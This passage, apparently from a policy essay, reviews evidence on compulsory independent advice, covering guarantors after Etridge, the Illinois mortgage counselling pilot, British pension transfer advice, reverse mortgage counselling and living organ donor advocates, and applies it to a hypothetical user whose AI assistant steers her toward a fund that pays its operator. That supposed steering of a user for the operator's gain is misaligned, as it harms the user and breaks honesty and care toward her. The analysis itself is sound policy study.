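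Rowan found the same fear in England and Wales, where *Etridge* leaves a badly advised wife to sue her solicitor. Some interviewees thought the safest response was to stick closely to the documents. A solicitor who does this can use a checklist to prove that he mentioned every risk. If he comments on the husband's business or the marriage, he may be wrong and will have more to defend.

Solicitors' habits from commercial work may matter as much as fear. A company that hires a commercial solicitor has usually decided what it wants and expects him to complete the deal. Rowan argues that most interviewees treated guarantors the same way, as if the loan were the client's goal and the advice a formality. Rowan reads *Etridge* as requiring the solicitor to learn about the guarantor's circumstances and use his judgement about her interests.

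That reading is demanding, since Lord Nicholls did not expect solicitors to investigate whether a wife was acting freely. But he called his list of topics a "core minimum" and said that the rest of the advice would depend on the client. Even on a less demanding reading, a solicitor who gives every guarantor the same talk does not meet his standard.

Two of Fehlberg's guarantors were visibly upset when they signed, and both times the solicitor carried on. A solicitor Fehlberg interviewed was not surprised: "You're talking about an English solicitor who would pretend not to notice." Rowan gave interviewees invented cases, including a client in tears and a clearly vulnerable one. Across the interviews, some solicitors described things they had done, or would do if faced with a dilemma, that Rowan considered unethical.

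An AI advocate would have more time than a solicitor on a small fixed fee, but its maker might be just as afraid of lawsuits. If so, the maker could train it to list the fund's charges and then tell Maria to consult a professional.

### Advice on the day of signing

Of the ten Australian guarantors who remembered how soon they signed after receiving advice, five signed the same day and two more within two days. By then, other people had usually settled the deal. Of Fehlberg's 22 guarantors, 18 had taken no part in planning or negotiating it. Refusing becomes harder as the work and promises accumulate, because the guarantor would have to wreck an arrangement her family is counting on. One barrister told Lovric and Millbank that a guarantor probably already feels morally committed to the borrower by the time she gets advice.

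One woman in their survey had agreed to guarantee $100,000 so that her husband could buy a share of his office space. When the contract arrived, she discovered that the guarantee had no limit. She consulted a solicitor, understood the risk and tried to have the contract changed, but by then it was too late to find another lender. After long negotiations, the lender offered only a letter saying that it usually consulted guarantors about changes to their loans. The letter had no legal force, but she signed the guarantee.

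One remedy is a cooling-off period, in which a guarantor can change her mind. In the survey, 52% said it would have helped them and 31% said it would not. Another guarantor could have used one. Her husband took her to the bank without warning, and she signed documents she could not read because she didn't have her glasses. She went back the next day and asked the bank to ignore what she had signed. An employee reassured her, but the bank did nothing, and she later had to pay the debt.

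Extra time to decide helps less when someone has to spend it with the person pressing her. One woman who had a week to decide said her husband "hassled" her every day, with so much shouting that the neighbours knew. Similarly, making Maria wait a week would do little good if her assistant could keep bringing up the fund.

### Sound advice that guarantors ignored

Of the Australian solicitors, 73% said that in the previous ten years they had advised a client not to sign, and 89% of those said the client had gone ahead. The 89% figure counts solicitors rather than clients, and it relies on memory. But it is the best evidence in these studies of how often strong advice changes a decision, because solicitors also meet people who refuse. Fehlberg similarly concluded that even thorough and impartial advice would have led very few of the 22 guarantors to refuse.

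Many guarantors already suspected the risks they were warned about. More than half of those surveyed by Lovric and Millbank had been nervous from the start, and 42% agreed that signing was silly but that they did it anyway. Many were more worried about what would happen if they refused, and 41% signed partly because refusing might damage their relationship with the borrower. Sixteen people, fourteen of them women, said they had been too scared not to sign.

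About a third of the guarantors felt they had no choice. The idea that they could refuse had never come up for five of Fehlberg's guarantors. Lovric and Millbank took their title from the evidence of Mrs Stavrianos, who described how her husband used to ask for her signature: "He was asking me to sign it, not whether I would."

Lovric and Millbank also cite Supriya Singh, who studied women in Australian family businesses and used the phrase "informed powerlessness" for women who knew about the finances but could not influence the decisions. More information from a solicitor does not give such a woman an income of her own or a say in the business.

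Ignoring advice is not always a sign of influence. Mr V, a 74-year-old pensioner with a university education, mortgaged his home to help his son-in-law build a shopping centre. He felt indebted to his son-in-law for sponsoring his migration to Australia. The son-in-law defaulted and eventually left Mr V's daughter, and Mr V lost his home. He still said that anyone in his position would do the same. He may have been under family pressure so deep that he no longer noticed it, or he may have decided for himself what gratitude required. An adviser would have had to talk to him about his sense of debt as well as the mortgage to have any chance of telling which.

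Lovric and Millbank did not directly ask guarantors whether they would have signed regardless of what anyone told them. Some comments suggest they would have, such as one from a parent who would "do anything" for her children. But 61% said more written information would have helped at the time, and 55% said the same of a simple spoken explanation. People who have lost money have reason to believe they would have acted differently if they had known more. Even so, a third said they had not understood what they were doing, so better explanations would probably have stopped some of them from signing.

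In many cases, Australian courts have refused to release a guarantor who had been misled or badly advised, reasoning that she would have signed anyway out of loyalty. In *National Australia Bank v Mitolo*, the court accepted that Mrs Mitolo's English was poor and that she could have understood little of the solicitor's advice. But because she generally left financial decisions to her husband, the court held that "she stands or falls with" him and her son.

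In *Thorne*, by contrast, signing against advice helped to prove undue influence. The cases differ partly because *Mitolo* involved three parties, and in such cases advice also protects the lender. But the result is harsh, because the more completely a wife defers to her husband, the more easily the bank can argue that advice would have made no difference.

### Solicitors who did more

Some solicitors did more than explain the form. One told Lovric and Millbank about a mother who was considering a guarantee for her daughter. The solicitor suggested that she instead lend her daughter a small sum, enough for the deposit on a block of land, so that she could help without putting her own home at risk.

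This advice addressed the mother's wish to help her daughter. A warning alone would have left her to choose between risking her house and refusing her daughter, whereas the loan gave her another way to help. Lovric and Millbank mention alternatives an adviser might raise, including a cap on the guarantee or a loan at a higher interest rate that needs no guarantor. To suggest any of them, the adviser has to meet the client before the terms are final and ask why she wants to sign.

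A few of Rowan's interviewees also tried to get to know the guarantor, talk through her options and tell her whether they thought she should go ahead. Neither study checked whether these clients decided differently.

Another Australian solicitor wrote that most guarantors sign for emotional reasons whatever anyone tells them, so the only way to protect them is to ban certain kinds of guarantee.

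## What compulsory advice did to borrowers and pension savers

In 2006 Illinois required some mortgage borrowers in part of Chicago to see a counsellor, but not similar borrowers elsewhere in the city. This allowed a comparison that the studies of guarantors lacked. The results point mainly to deterrence, since the requirement changed what lenders offered and what borrowers chose mostly before anyone had spoken to a counsellor.

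### The Illinois mortgage pilot

Illinois already had rules against predatory loans, but lenders kept redesigning their products to escape them. When regulators targeted mortgages with a large final payment, lenders began to push mortgages with a low rate that rose steeply after two or three years. Michael Madigan, the Speaker of the Illinois House, then sponsored a law that sent borrowers to a counsellor. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Borrowing Trouble*, officials expected borrowers to look for better loans once a counsellor had shown them the traps in their offers.

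The pilot began in September 2006 in ten neighbouring ZIP codes (postal districts) in southwest Chicago. Whether borrowers had to get counselling depended on both their credit score and the type of loan (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2014, *The Effectiveness of Mandatory Mortgage Counseling*). Credit scores run from 300 to 850, and lenders regard anything below about 620 as poor.

| Credit score | Loans that required counselling |
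|---|---|
| 620 or below | Any loan |
| 621 to 650 | Interest-only loans, loans whose rate could change within three years, loans without proof of income, repeat refinancing within a year, and everything in the row below |
| Above 650 | Loans with a penalty for early repayment, loans whose balance could grow, and loans with closing costs above 5% |

The session lasted one to two hours. A counsellor from an agency approved by the federal housing department, HUD, explained the offer, checked the borrower's income and spending, and warned of common pitfalls. Counsellors were not supposed to pick the best mortgage for the borrower, who could ignore their recommendations. The lender had to pay the $300 fee.

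The law was much stricter with lenders than with borrowers. Counsellors entered their findings in a state database, including whether the fees looked excessive and whether the borrower could afford the loan. The county would not register a mortgage without a certificate of counselling or exemption, and a lender could lose its right to foreclose over a clerical error. But the law covered only state-licensed lenders, which had made 64% of the area's mortgages in 2005. Most banks were exempt.

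### What the counsellors found

About 1,200 borrowers attended a session. Housing Action Illinois' *Findings from the HB 4050 Predatory Lending Database Pilot Program* (2007) reports that counsellors told more than half of them they could not afford the loan or were very close to the limit. The counsellors put that limit at 45% of pre-tax income for housing costs, other debts and commitments such as childcare combined. They saw signs of fraud in 9% of the loans, and 22% had interest rates more than three percentage points above a standard benchmark. Only 12% of the loans raised no concerns.

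More than 60% of the borrowers were getting adjustable-rate loans, and the overwhelming majority of them were surprised to hear it. Brokers had told them the rate was fixed, without mentioning that it would stay fixed for only one to three years. Nearly 90% of the loans made without proof of income overstated what the borrower earned. When a counsellor asked one broker about this, he replied that overstating income "is the purpose of a stated income loan".

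These figures come from the counselling agencies, which wanted the programme to continue and wrote their own definitions because the state regulator refused to supply any. But there is some evidence that their warnings were accurate. *Predatory Lending and the Subprime Crisis* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2013) tracked 121 loans that went ahead after counselling. Borrowers whose loans had worried the counsellor were more likely than the others to fall seriously behind within 18 months. The gap was 6.5 percentage points, and 12.3 points where the counsellor had suspected fraud. With so few loans, the 6.5-point gap could be due to chance.

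### Who changed their choices

The researchers measured the pilot's effect with a method called difference-in-differences. They took the change in the pilot area and subtracted the change over the same period in similar places outside it:

effect = (pilot area during − pilot area before) − (comparison area during − comparison area before)

For example, applications to state-licensed lenders fell by 51% in the pilot area and by 14% in the comparison area, so the pilot's estimated effect is the difference of 37 points. Subtracting the comparison area's decline removes the effect of anything that hit both areas equally, such as the start of the housing slump in late 2006. But the estimate is wrong if applications would have fallen further in the pilot area anyway. To reduce that risk, the researchers chose twelve Chicago ZIP codes for comparison that had similar incomes, poverty, unemployment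 and minority populations. As a second check, they matched each loan in the pilot area with a similar one made elsewhere in the city in the same month.

Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that borrowers with the lowest credit scores, who all had to take counselling, took fewer risky loans from the lenders that stayed in the area. If counselling worked by informing people, this group should have changed its choices the most. Borrowers who could avoid counselling by choosing a different loan did change their choices. Those with scores of 621 to 650 became 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to take the interest-only, early-reset and unproven-income loans that required it. Borrowers with higher scores could take those loans without counselling and continued to do so, but they took fewer loans with early-repayment penalties, growing balances or high closing costs, which did require it.

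The law's labels do not easily explain this pattern. Everyone in Chicago could learn that the state considered these loans risky, yet each group mainly avoided the loans that would have required it to attend a counselling session. The middle group fits the pattern imperfectly, because its borrowers could also have avoided counselling by refusing early-repayment penalties, but did not measurably do so. *Financial Education versus Costly Counseling* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the study, reports that risky contracts fell by between 10 and 40 percent among borrowers who could avoid counselling.

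Nobody knows whether borrowers, brokers or lenders were avoiding the loans that required advice. A borrower may have chosen a plainer loan to save an afternoon, or a broker may have suggested one to save $300 and keep the file out of the state's database. Of the remaining lenders, 89% still offered risky interest-only or early-reset loans in the area, but they may have steered particular customers away from them. Similarly, if the fund required an advocate, Maria's assistant might suggest a different fund, and she would never know that the rule had affected her.

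### Why the sessions themselves did so little

Counselled borrowers ended up with marginally less debt, about $1,500 on average, and their interest rates were no better. They were also no more likely to turn down a loan offer, although counsellors had told most of them that they couldn't afford the loan or should look for another.

The rules discouraged them from following that advice, because a borrower who shopped around had to attend another counselling session for each new lender's offer. Many sessions also took place only days before the loan was due to close, when someone refinancing to pay urgent bills could not easily start over, much like the guarantors who saw a solicitor on the day they signed. Agarwal and colleagues recommend holding the session before anyone schedules the closing. For Maria, the equivalent would be to see an advocate before the assistant narrowed her options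 to a single fund and a button.

The most direct evidence on how borrowers responded comes from 191 counselling sessions at one agency. About 19% of the borrowers dropped the loan offer, more often when the counsellor had called it unaffordable or fraudulent. This suggests some people listened, although a few borrowers drop out even without counselling. But about half of the problem loans that went ahead were unchanged. Counsellors commonly recommended fixed rates, yet as many borrowers switched from fixed to adjustable rates as from adjustable to fixed.

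This agency may not have been typical, because its counsellors had no concerns about at least 101 of the 191 loans (53%), compared with 12% across the whole pilot. Borrowers elsewhere heard many more warnings and may have reacted differently. But the comparison between areas, which covers all the agencies, also showed little change among the borrowers who had to attend.

The paperwork for the sessions had one clearer effect. Loans without proof of income became rarer even among low-score borrowers, who could not avoid counselling by choosing another loan. They had to bring evidence of their income to the session, and the counsellor entered the figures in the state database. A lender that had relied on an inflated income could now expect a public agency to have the true figure. The 2013 analysis, which did not separate borrowers by score in this way, detected no such fall.

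### Lenders left

Agarwal and colleagues counted 89 active state-licensed lenders in the pilot area before the law took effect and 46 during it. These lenders made 2,046 mortgages there in August 2006 and 785 in September. Their lending fell by 61% over the pilot, far more than lending fell in the comparison area. Exempt lenders barely increased their lending, so most of the borrowers who lost a lender did not find another nearby.

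Housing Action Illinois denied that the pilot had significantly restricted credit. It pointed out that more than 300 licensed firms had arranged loans in the area, and that the pilot had run through the slowest months of the year in a softening market. But the comparison area went through the same slow months and the same softening market. Agarwal and colleagues add that more than 300 brokers represented nine of the remaining lenders, so many firms could have been arranging loans from only a few lenders.

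The prospect of advice does not explain all of this. A lender that feared losing its right to foreclose because of a clerical error had a good reason to leave, whatever a counsellor might tell its customers. Some lenders may have withdrawn to embarrass the legislature, and they gave up little business by leaving because the law covered only ten ZIP codes. A rule covering a whole country would be harder to escape. Lenders also seem to have feared the database more than they needed to, since the counsellors knew of no case in which the regulator had investigated the fraud they reported.

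Lenders that left had made somewhat worse loans than those that stayed. Of the mortgages they made in 2005, 11.6% defaulted within 18 months, compared with 10.4% for the others. But most of the loans that disappeared would probably have been repaid, at least for a while. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how many of the missing subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) would have defaulted. If x is that rate, then

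(26.4% − 7.0%) × 46.3% + x × 53.7% = 26.4%

The left side combines the loans still made during the pilot, 46.3% of the usual number, with the 53.7% that were not. The default rate on the loans still made was 7 points below the comparison sample's 26.4%. Solving for x gives a default rate of 32.4% for the missing loans, so about two thirds of them would have lasted 18 months without a default. Some of those borrowers would still have overpaid, but others lost a loan they needed and could manage. The earlier cost-benefit rule leaves out this kind of loss.

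### Four papers, three accounts of the defaults

The same researchers wrote four papers about the pilot, which explain its effect on defaults differently. Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues (2009) reported the most encouraging result in *Do Financial Counseling Mandates Improve Mortgage Choice and Performance?* Borrowers with low credit scores in the pilot area were about 4.5 percentage points less likely to default within 18 months than similar borrowers outside it. The normal rate before the pilot was 17%. The gap remained when the researchers included only lenders that had stayed. They attributed it mainly to lenders choosing borrowers more carefully because an outsider would see the file.

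Four years later, Agarwal and colleagues found no reliable effect on borrowers as a whole. Among low-score borrowers who used state-licensed lenders, defaults fell by 6 to 7 percentage points, from about 27%, but only in comparison with the individually matched loans. This time the difference disappeared when they looked only at lenders that had stayed, so they concluded that defaults had fallen because the worst lenders left.

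The 2014 and 2020 papers are mostly about which loans people chose, but the 2020 paper also charts defaults. The American Economic Association's *Steering clear of risky mortgages* (2020) summarises that chart. Among borrowers who had to attend counselling, defaults were lower for about a year and a half, then rose until the improvement had almost disappeared. The improvement was larger among borrowers who could avoid counselling by taking safer loans.

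According to all four papers, the content of the sessions had little influence on borrowers' choices. They differ on whether the remaining lenders improved or the bad ones just left. The answer depends partly on which lenders count as having stayed. The 2009 analysis included those that made at least one loan a week on average. The 2013 analysis included those that kept at least a tenth of their earlier volume. It also separated the lenders that the law covered from those it exempted, which makes it the better guide. But a gap that disappears in a smaller sample might still exist and be too small to detect, so the pilot may also have made the remaining lenders somewhat more careful.

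Under either explanation, the advice itself contributed little. The pilot seems to have helped by keeping some lenders and loans away from borrowers. A ban or stricter licensing might have done the same without counsellors.

### The backlash, and the trigger that survived

Politicians had competed to have their districts included in the pilot, which was supposed to last four years but lasted 20 weeks. More than 80% of the area's residents were Black or Hispanic, and many saw the law as discriminatory. Community activists formed a Coalition to Rescind HB4050 (the bill's number), while lenders and estate agents complained about the cost and the lost business. American Banker's *Illinois Counseling Pilot Met with 'No, Thanks'* reports that even consumer advocates disliked the programme.

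Illinois later extended counselling to the whole of Cook County, which includes Chicago, and made the requirement depend on the type of loan. FindLaw's *Counselor; required information* shows that in January 2025 the law still required counsellors to file their findings in the state database.

The choice between these triggers matters for an AI rule. A borrower can't quickly change her credit score or address, so a rule based on them gives her no safer option to switch to, and it implies that the state doubts her judgment. If the rule is based on the loan, she can choose a different one. An AI rule that required an advocate for elderly users, or for users who had relied on an assistant for years, would be like the credit-score trigger. A rule that applied when the seller pays the operator would be more like the loan trigger. The operator could avoid that rule by proposing a fund that pays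 it nothing, which would probably help Maria more than the consultation. But the history of Illinois lending law suggests that some operators would look for loopholes instead.

### Advice on giving up a pension

A defined benefit pension is an employer's promise of an income for life. In Britain, members can often exchange this promise for a lump sum in a personal pension. They can then invest the money, draw on it when they like or leave it to their family, but they may also lose it or run out. Since April 2015, anyone whose promised pension is worth more than £30,000 has had to take advice from a regulated adviser before making the exchange, although they do not have to follow it.

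The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects advisers to start by assuming that a transfer out of a defined benefit pension is unlikely to suit the client. Its *Defined benefit pension transfers* covers 234,951 people who took advice between April 2015 and September 2018 on pensions worth an average of £352,303. Advisers recommended a transfer to 69% of these people. Six in ten firms recommended it to at least three quarters of their clients.

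A high figure does not prove that the advice was bad, because people with a good reason to transfer, such as a short life expectancy, are more likely to seek advice. Another 59,086 people dropped out after an introductory conversation that firms call triage, and counting them lowers the share to 55%. The FCA's inspections give better grounds for concern. In 2018 it checked client files at 18 firms. Its *Key findings on our recent work on pension transfer advice* states that less than half of the advice was suitable. For ordinary investment advice, the figure was around 90%. The FCA had chosen these firms because it was worried about the market, so the result does not describe all advisers.

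The best-known failures involved British Steel, whose workers had to decide quickly what to do with their pensions when the scheme was restructured in 2017. The FCA's *Defined benefit pension transfers market data October 2018-March 2020* refers to the "high levels of unsuitable advice" they received. It lists 254 firms, all still active in 2020, that had recommended a transfer to 3,427 members. The FCA reviewed files from the scheme and judged nearly half of the advice unsuitable. All of these members had seen a qualified adviser who had a legal duty to act in their interests.

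### Paid only if the client says yes

Many advisers charged a fee only if the transfer went ahead, a practice known as contingent charging. An adviser who charged 2% on a £350,000 pension would earn £7,000 if the client transferred and nothing if he persuaded the client to stay. In 2018 a committee of MPs called for a ban. MoneyAge's *FOI request highlights impact of contingent charging on DB pension transfers* quotes the committee's reason, that "genuine independence is not compatible" with such a reward.

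The FCA held back, considering a causal link between contingent charging and unsuitable advice "difficult to prove", according to Corporate Adviser. The regulator later released figures to the pensions consultancy LCP under freedom of information law. In those figures, reported by Financial Planning Today, 68.25% of advised clients transferred at firms that used only contingent charging, compared with 27.97% at firms that never used it.

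How advisers are paid probably explains a good part of that 40-point gap, but not necessarily all of it. Someone who has already decided to transfer may prefer a firm that charges nothing upfront, while someone who pays a fixed fee may want to know whether to stay. Unlike these figures, experiments that assign advisers' pay at random can separate the two explanations.

Other FCA data fit the pay explanation. Between October 2018 and March 2020, the average pension was worth £405,178 when advisers recommended a transfer and £267,814 when they did not. A percentage fee would produce that pattern, though richer clients can also bear the risk more easily. Only 1% of people advised to transfer moved their money into a workplace pension. This concerned the FCA, which made advisers justify any alternative from October 2020. In the earlier period, 70% of clients who were advised to transfer, or who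 went ahead against advice, signed up for ongoing paid advice from the same firm. A firm could therefore profit from a transfer for years, even if it charged a flat fee for the first recommendation.

The FCA banned most contingent charging in October 2020, with an exception for certain people who are more likely to benefit from advice and may be unable to pay for it otherwise. But advisers had become more cautious before the ban. The share of clients advised to transfer fell from a peak of 72% in 2017 to 54% in the six months to March 2020, according to Actuarial Post's *New FCA data on DB transfer market highlight worrying trends*. Inspections, criticism and the threat of compensation claims probably contributed to this caution. In a 2025 evaluation, the FCA concluded that its package of changes had the intended impact, but called the findings nuanced.

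Transfers have since become rare, falling from 18,080 in 2022/23 to 6,418 in 2024/25, according to Actuarial Post. The ban is one possible cause. Another is the rise in interest rates on government bonds, which shrank the lump sums on offer.

An advocate for Maria who earned a fee only when she invested would have the same conflict as her assistant's operator. A flat fee removes that reward, but an adviser still has a reason to say no, because a client who transfers a pension on bad advice can claim compensation, while one who stays on overcautious advice will seldom complain.

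### Why most people obeyed a "no"

British savers seem to have followed advice far more often than the Chicago borrowers or the Australian guarantors. Of the 72,904 people whom advisers told not to transfer their pensions between 2015 and 2018, only 13% had the same firm arrange the transfer anyway. The share of these "insistent clients", as the industry calls them, later fell to 8%.

One reason is that these savers had little to lose by refusing a transfer. They kept a secure income, had no closing date to meet, and did not have to disappoint a husband or child who needed the money. Maria is in much the same position, so an advocate who told her not to invest might be more persuasive than the solicitors were with guarantors.

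The other reason is that only 26% of the firms would arrange a transfer for an insistent client, and that fell to 9% in the later period. A client of any other firm who wanted to ignore the advice had to find someone else to handle the transfer. Some may have done so, and the 13% would not include them. The law left the decision to the saver, but in practice many advisers could veto it, a power Lord Nicholls had refused to give solicitors in *Etridge*.

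It also became harder to find an adviser. The number of firms with permission to advise on these transfers fell from 3,042 in 2018 to 1,521 when the FCA published its second set of data. Of the firms that had recently given such advice, 28% had insurance policies with exclusions and 9% had no cover. When advice is compulsory and few people will give it, someone with a good reason to transfer may be unable to do so. Illinois counsellors had warned of a similar shortage, estimating that extending the pilot to the whole county would require at least 25 more counsellors, an increase of 60%. An AI adviser could easily meet such demand, unless its maker could not insure it.

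### Compensation that depends on interest rates

A client who received unsuitable advice can claim compensation from the firm that gave it. The compensation is meant to put him in the position he would have been in had he kept his pension. Professional Pensions' *DB transfer redress payments projected to fall to record lows* (2026) reports that the actuarial firm First Actuarial forecast these payments would reach record lows in the third quarter of 2026.

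The compensation calculation compares what the client now has with the cost of replacing the lost pension. Higher interest rates reduce that cost, so lower payments don't show that the advice was better than people had thought. Two steelworkers who received the same bad advice on the same day could get very different sums, depending on when their cases were settled. An adviser's expected penalty also depends on markets he can't predict, which makes compensation an erratic deterrent to bad advice. If Maria could claim against an advocate only when her fund had lost money, an adviser who carelessly approved a bad fund in a rising market would pay nothing.

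### Reverse mortgages and the counsellors' own records

A reverse mortgage lets an older homeowner borrow against a home without making monthly repayments. Interest builds up until the loan comes due, which happens when the owner dies, sells or moves out. The United States insures most of these loans through its Home Equity Conversion Mortgage programme, which requires every applicant to see an independent counsellor first. No score determines who must attend, and applicants can't avoid the session by choosing a safer version of the loan, so the scheme depends almost entirely on what the counsellor says.

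In 2009 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as applicants in 15 counselling sessions. The counsellors generally gave accurate and useful information, but none covered every topic HUD required. In seven sessions, the counsellor left out the required information on alternatives to the loan, National Mortgage News reports. A homeowner who needs money for repairs, for example, may be better off with a grant or a smaller home. The solicitor in *Inche Noriah* made the same mistake by never mentioning a will.

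Some counsellors also overstated the length of their sessions in HUD's records, which made the counselling look more thorough than it was. HUD had several controls meant to ensure that applicants received the required information, but HousingWire notes that HUD had never tested whether they worked. The GAO checked what counsellors covered in fifteen sessions, which is too few to show how common these problems were across the country, and it did not examine whether homeowners made better decisions afterwards.

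Ellis's *Fewer than half of DB transfers deemed suitable by FCA* describes a review of 88 recommendations to transfer British defined benefit pensions. The regulator judged 47% suitable and 17% unsuitable, and could not reach a conclusion on the other 36%. The FCA's *Defined Benefit (DB) transfers* reports that files often didn't record how much clients expected to earn and spend in retirement, or what they wanted their pensions to do for them. The adviser may have asked those questions and kept no notes, or may never have asked them, in which case the advice could not have been good.

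The Illinois database worked better as a deterrent because counsellors reported on someone else's conduct and the lender could not edit their reports. A complete transcript of Maria's session with an AI advocate would show whether it had mentioned cheaper funds and how long she spent with it. The transcript would also contain her finances and perhaps her family troubles, so a regulator would need a way to inspect a sample of transcripts without giving the operator access to the rest.

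## Advocates for living organ donors and for children questioned by police

A solicitor could tell a guarantor not to sign, and an Illinois counsellor could tell a borrower that she couldn't afford a loan, but neither could stop the deal. People who offer a kidney to a relative and children in police custody also make serious decisions while others hope for a particular answer. The law requires both groups to meet a protector before they decide, though only some of these protectors can help to block the decision.

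### The American donor advocate

A living donor gives a kidney or part of her liver to someone else, often a relative who may die without it. The operation carries risks and does nothing for her own health. The hospital also has a stake, because transplant programmes want to perform more transplants. In *The Independent Living Donor Advocate*, Hays, LaPointe Rudow and colleagues trace the idea of separate care for donors to the surgeon Joseph Murray, who assembled a second team for the donor before the first living-donor transplant. Transplant professionals recommended independent advocates in 2000, and a federal advisory committee did the same after a liver donor died in New York in 2002.

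Since June 2007, a transplant programme that uses living donors has had to provide an advocate for them to receive payment from Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older and disabled people. The rule, set out in eCFR's *Condition of participation*, requires the advocate to know about transplantation, medical ethics and informed consent, and to be able to discuss family pressure with the donor. The advocate must represent and advise the donor, promote the donor's interests, respect the donor's decision, and ensure that the decision is informed and free from coercion.

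According to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the advocate may suggest more questions, another talk with the family or a delay, but does not advise the donor on whether to donate. The judges in *Burch*, by contrast, wanted an adviser to tell Miss Burch whether someone in her position should sign. CMS says the patient receiving the organ should stay out of the room, and the discussion must not address the patient's needs. That keeps attention on the donor, but a woman who wants to save her brother can hardly explain why she wants to donate without mentioning what he needs. CMS also expects the advocate to cover any alternative treatment for him, which may be what she needs to hear about.

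An advocate can also help a donor who wants to refuse but is afraid to tell her family. Hays and colleagues say the advocate should help her withdraw and decide with her what to tell the patient. The National Kidney Foundation (2019), an American patients' organisation, notes that the donor, or the advocate on her behalf, can withdraw without the patient learning why. Guarantors had no such option, since a wife who refused to sign had to disappoint her husband openly, however good her solicitor was.

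### What advocates say they would do

In a national survey published in 2012, 120 advocates described their work. Steel and Humar report in *The Independent Living Donor Advocate* that a little over a third of those who gave a profession were nurses, a third were social workers and 13% were clergy. Of the 85 who described their pay, the transplant centre had hired and paid 35, another 40 did the job alongside other paid duties, and five were volunteers. When the researchers asked the advocates what made them independent, one answered "Independent in my title only". Federal rules require no particular background or training course, and some advocates had received little or no training.

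The gaps in training mattered because advocates disagreed about what donors could accept. American law forbids buying organs but lets a patient's family cover the wages a donor loses while recovering. Only 65% of the advocates considered that acceptable, so about a third might have discouraged lawful help, while 3% would have allowed a donor to accept a holiday with the patient's family.

The survey also described a donor whom the operation would harm. She understood the danger, the medical and psychological staff had approved her, and she still wanted to go ahead. About 51% of the advocates would not have approved the donation. Steel and Humar report that 20% would have approved it, but another account of the survey gives 29%. One advocate in ten did not know that advocates took any part in selecting donors.

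Nothing in the question suggested that anyone had pressured this donor, which means half of the advocates were prepared to go beyond checking her consent and judge whether the operation was good for her. Vittone and Crowell (2021), in *Ethical Challenges in Independent Living Donor Advocacy*, found the same leaning among 34 advocates recruited through an email list. These advocates ranked avoiding harm as their main principle and rated their duty to protect donors above their duty to advocate for them. The sample was small and made up of people who chose to reply, but its results agree with those of the larger sample.

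An advocate who disapproves of a donation cannot always stop it. The professionals who proposed advocates in 2000 wanted them to have a veto, but the federal rules do not mention one, and only a minority of advocates in the survey had it. Some programmes let the advocate settle disputes, while others leave them to a team vote or the director. Hays and colleagues recommend letting advocates veto a donation only when the donor is unwilling, uninformed or at high risk of coercion, which would leave medical judgments to the doctors. Opponents of the veto think the whole team should decide, because colleagues may know things about the donor that the advocate does not.

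Advocates rarely turned donors down for reasons within their own role, such as coercion or a poor understanding of the risks. They also gave reasons that were other people's responsibility, including medical conditions, or no one's, such as the donor's low socioeconomic status. It is hard to tell whether advocates make donors better off. Hays and colleagues had no outcome data to compare different arrangements, and they called for research on whether advocates affect donors' regret, satisfaction and trust.

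### Can a hospital's employee be independent?

In 2008, CMS told its inspectors that "independent" meant free of the transplant team's conflicts of interest, and that the hospital or even the transplant programme could still employ the advocate. In May 2019, it issued much stricter guidance. The advocate could not be associated with the programme "in any capacity even on a temporary or intermittent basis" (Blumberg, 2019, *CMS Interpretive Guidelines Related to Independent Living Donor Advocate or Advocate Team*), and had to interview every potential donor before the evaluation began.

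Blumberg, then president of the American Society of Transplantation, objected to both changes, arguing that an advocate who worked separately from the transplant team would know less about the risks of donation and might find it harder to halt an evaluation. Blumberg added that most people who approach a transplant centre never complete the evaluation, and that at the start they know too little for an advocate to check what they have understood. The National Kidney Foundation agreed and asked CMS to restore the 2008 guidance.

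Both organisations want more transplants to go ahead, and neither letter offers evidence that a hospital's own advocates protect donors as well as outsiders do. Their point about knowledge is still fair. An adviser who doesn't understand kidney surgery is of little use to a kidney donor, just as one who doesn't understand funds would be of little use to Maria. But an adviser can have that knowledge without working for the hospital. The Living Bank's *Independent Living Donor Advocacy* advertises transplant social workers who act as advocates for programmes in Houston and, by video, across the country. An outside adviser may still want to please whoever sends her clients, a problem Rowan found among English solicitors.

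After feedback from the industry, CMS's *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM)* (2024) again allowed hospitals to employ and supervise advocates. The advocate must keep out of routine transplant work and must be able to complain to a third party if the programme is not protecting a donor's rights. Hays and colleagues had recommended a further safeguard, a second supervisor outside the transplant programme. These measures probably help most in an open dispute. They do less about the milder pressure on an advocate who has lunch with the surgeons and knows how many transplants the programme hopes to do this year. In the survey, 39% of the advocates who answered attended meetings where the team discussed the patients waiting for organs as well as the donors.

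### Britain's independent assessors

British law makes it a crime to remove an organ from a living person for transplant unless the Human Tissue Authority (HTA), a regulator, is satisfied that the donor has validly consented and is receiving no reward. The HTA's *Guidance to Independent Assessors* (2015) explains how it checks this. An assessor from outside the clinical team interviews the donor and the patient separately, then normally sees them together, partly to watch how they behave with each other. Any interpreter must be a professional with no connection to the donor, the patient or the clinical team.

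The assessor reports to the HTA but does not advise the donor or decide the case. She shares what the donor tells her only with the HTA, so a British donor can admit her doubts without her surgeon hearing about them. In America, Hays and colleagues expect the advocate's findings to reach the rest of the donor's team and go into the donor's medical record.

Assessors' employment makes them less independent than the word "independent" suggests. Most are based in hospitals that perform transplants or refer patients for them. The HTA trains and accredits them and takes on the legal liability, but it does not pay them, while many hospitals do. A British assessor may depend on a hospital for income, much as an American advocate does. The important difference is that the British hospital has no say in the final decision.

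The Human Tissue Authority (HTA) has to judge whether outside influences are strong enough that the donor is no longer exercising her own free will. According to its draft *HTA Policy for the assessment of living organ donation cases* (2024), it asks whether anything about the case worries it so much that it cannot be satisfied, and it does not need proof that there was no pressure. Its warning signs include a wide gap between donor and patient in age, wealth or education. A panel of three board members, rather than staff, decides the case when the donor depends economically on a patient with whom she has no family or earlier emotional tie, for instance as his employee or tenant. Miss Burch's employer wanted a mortgage on her flat, but a request from him for her kidney might well have gone to that panel.

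This process almost never ends in refusal. The Human Tissue Authority (HTA) refused no applications from 2017 to 2021, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2022). It approved 1,105 donations in 2024, according to Porter's *Key Insights on Living Organ Donation in 2024*, so it probably handled several thousand cases in those five years.

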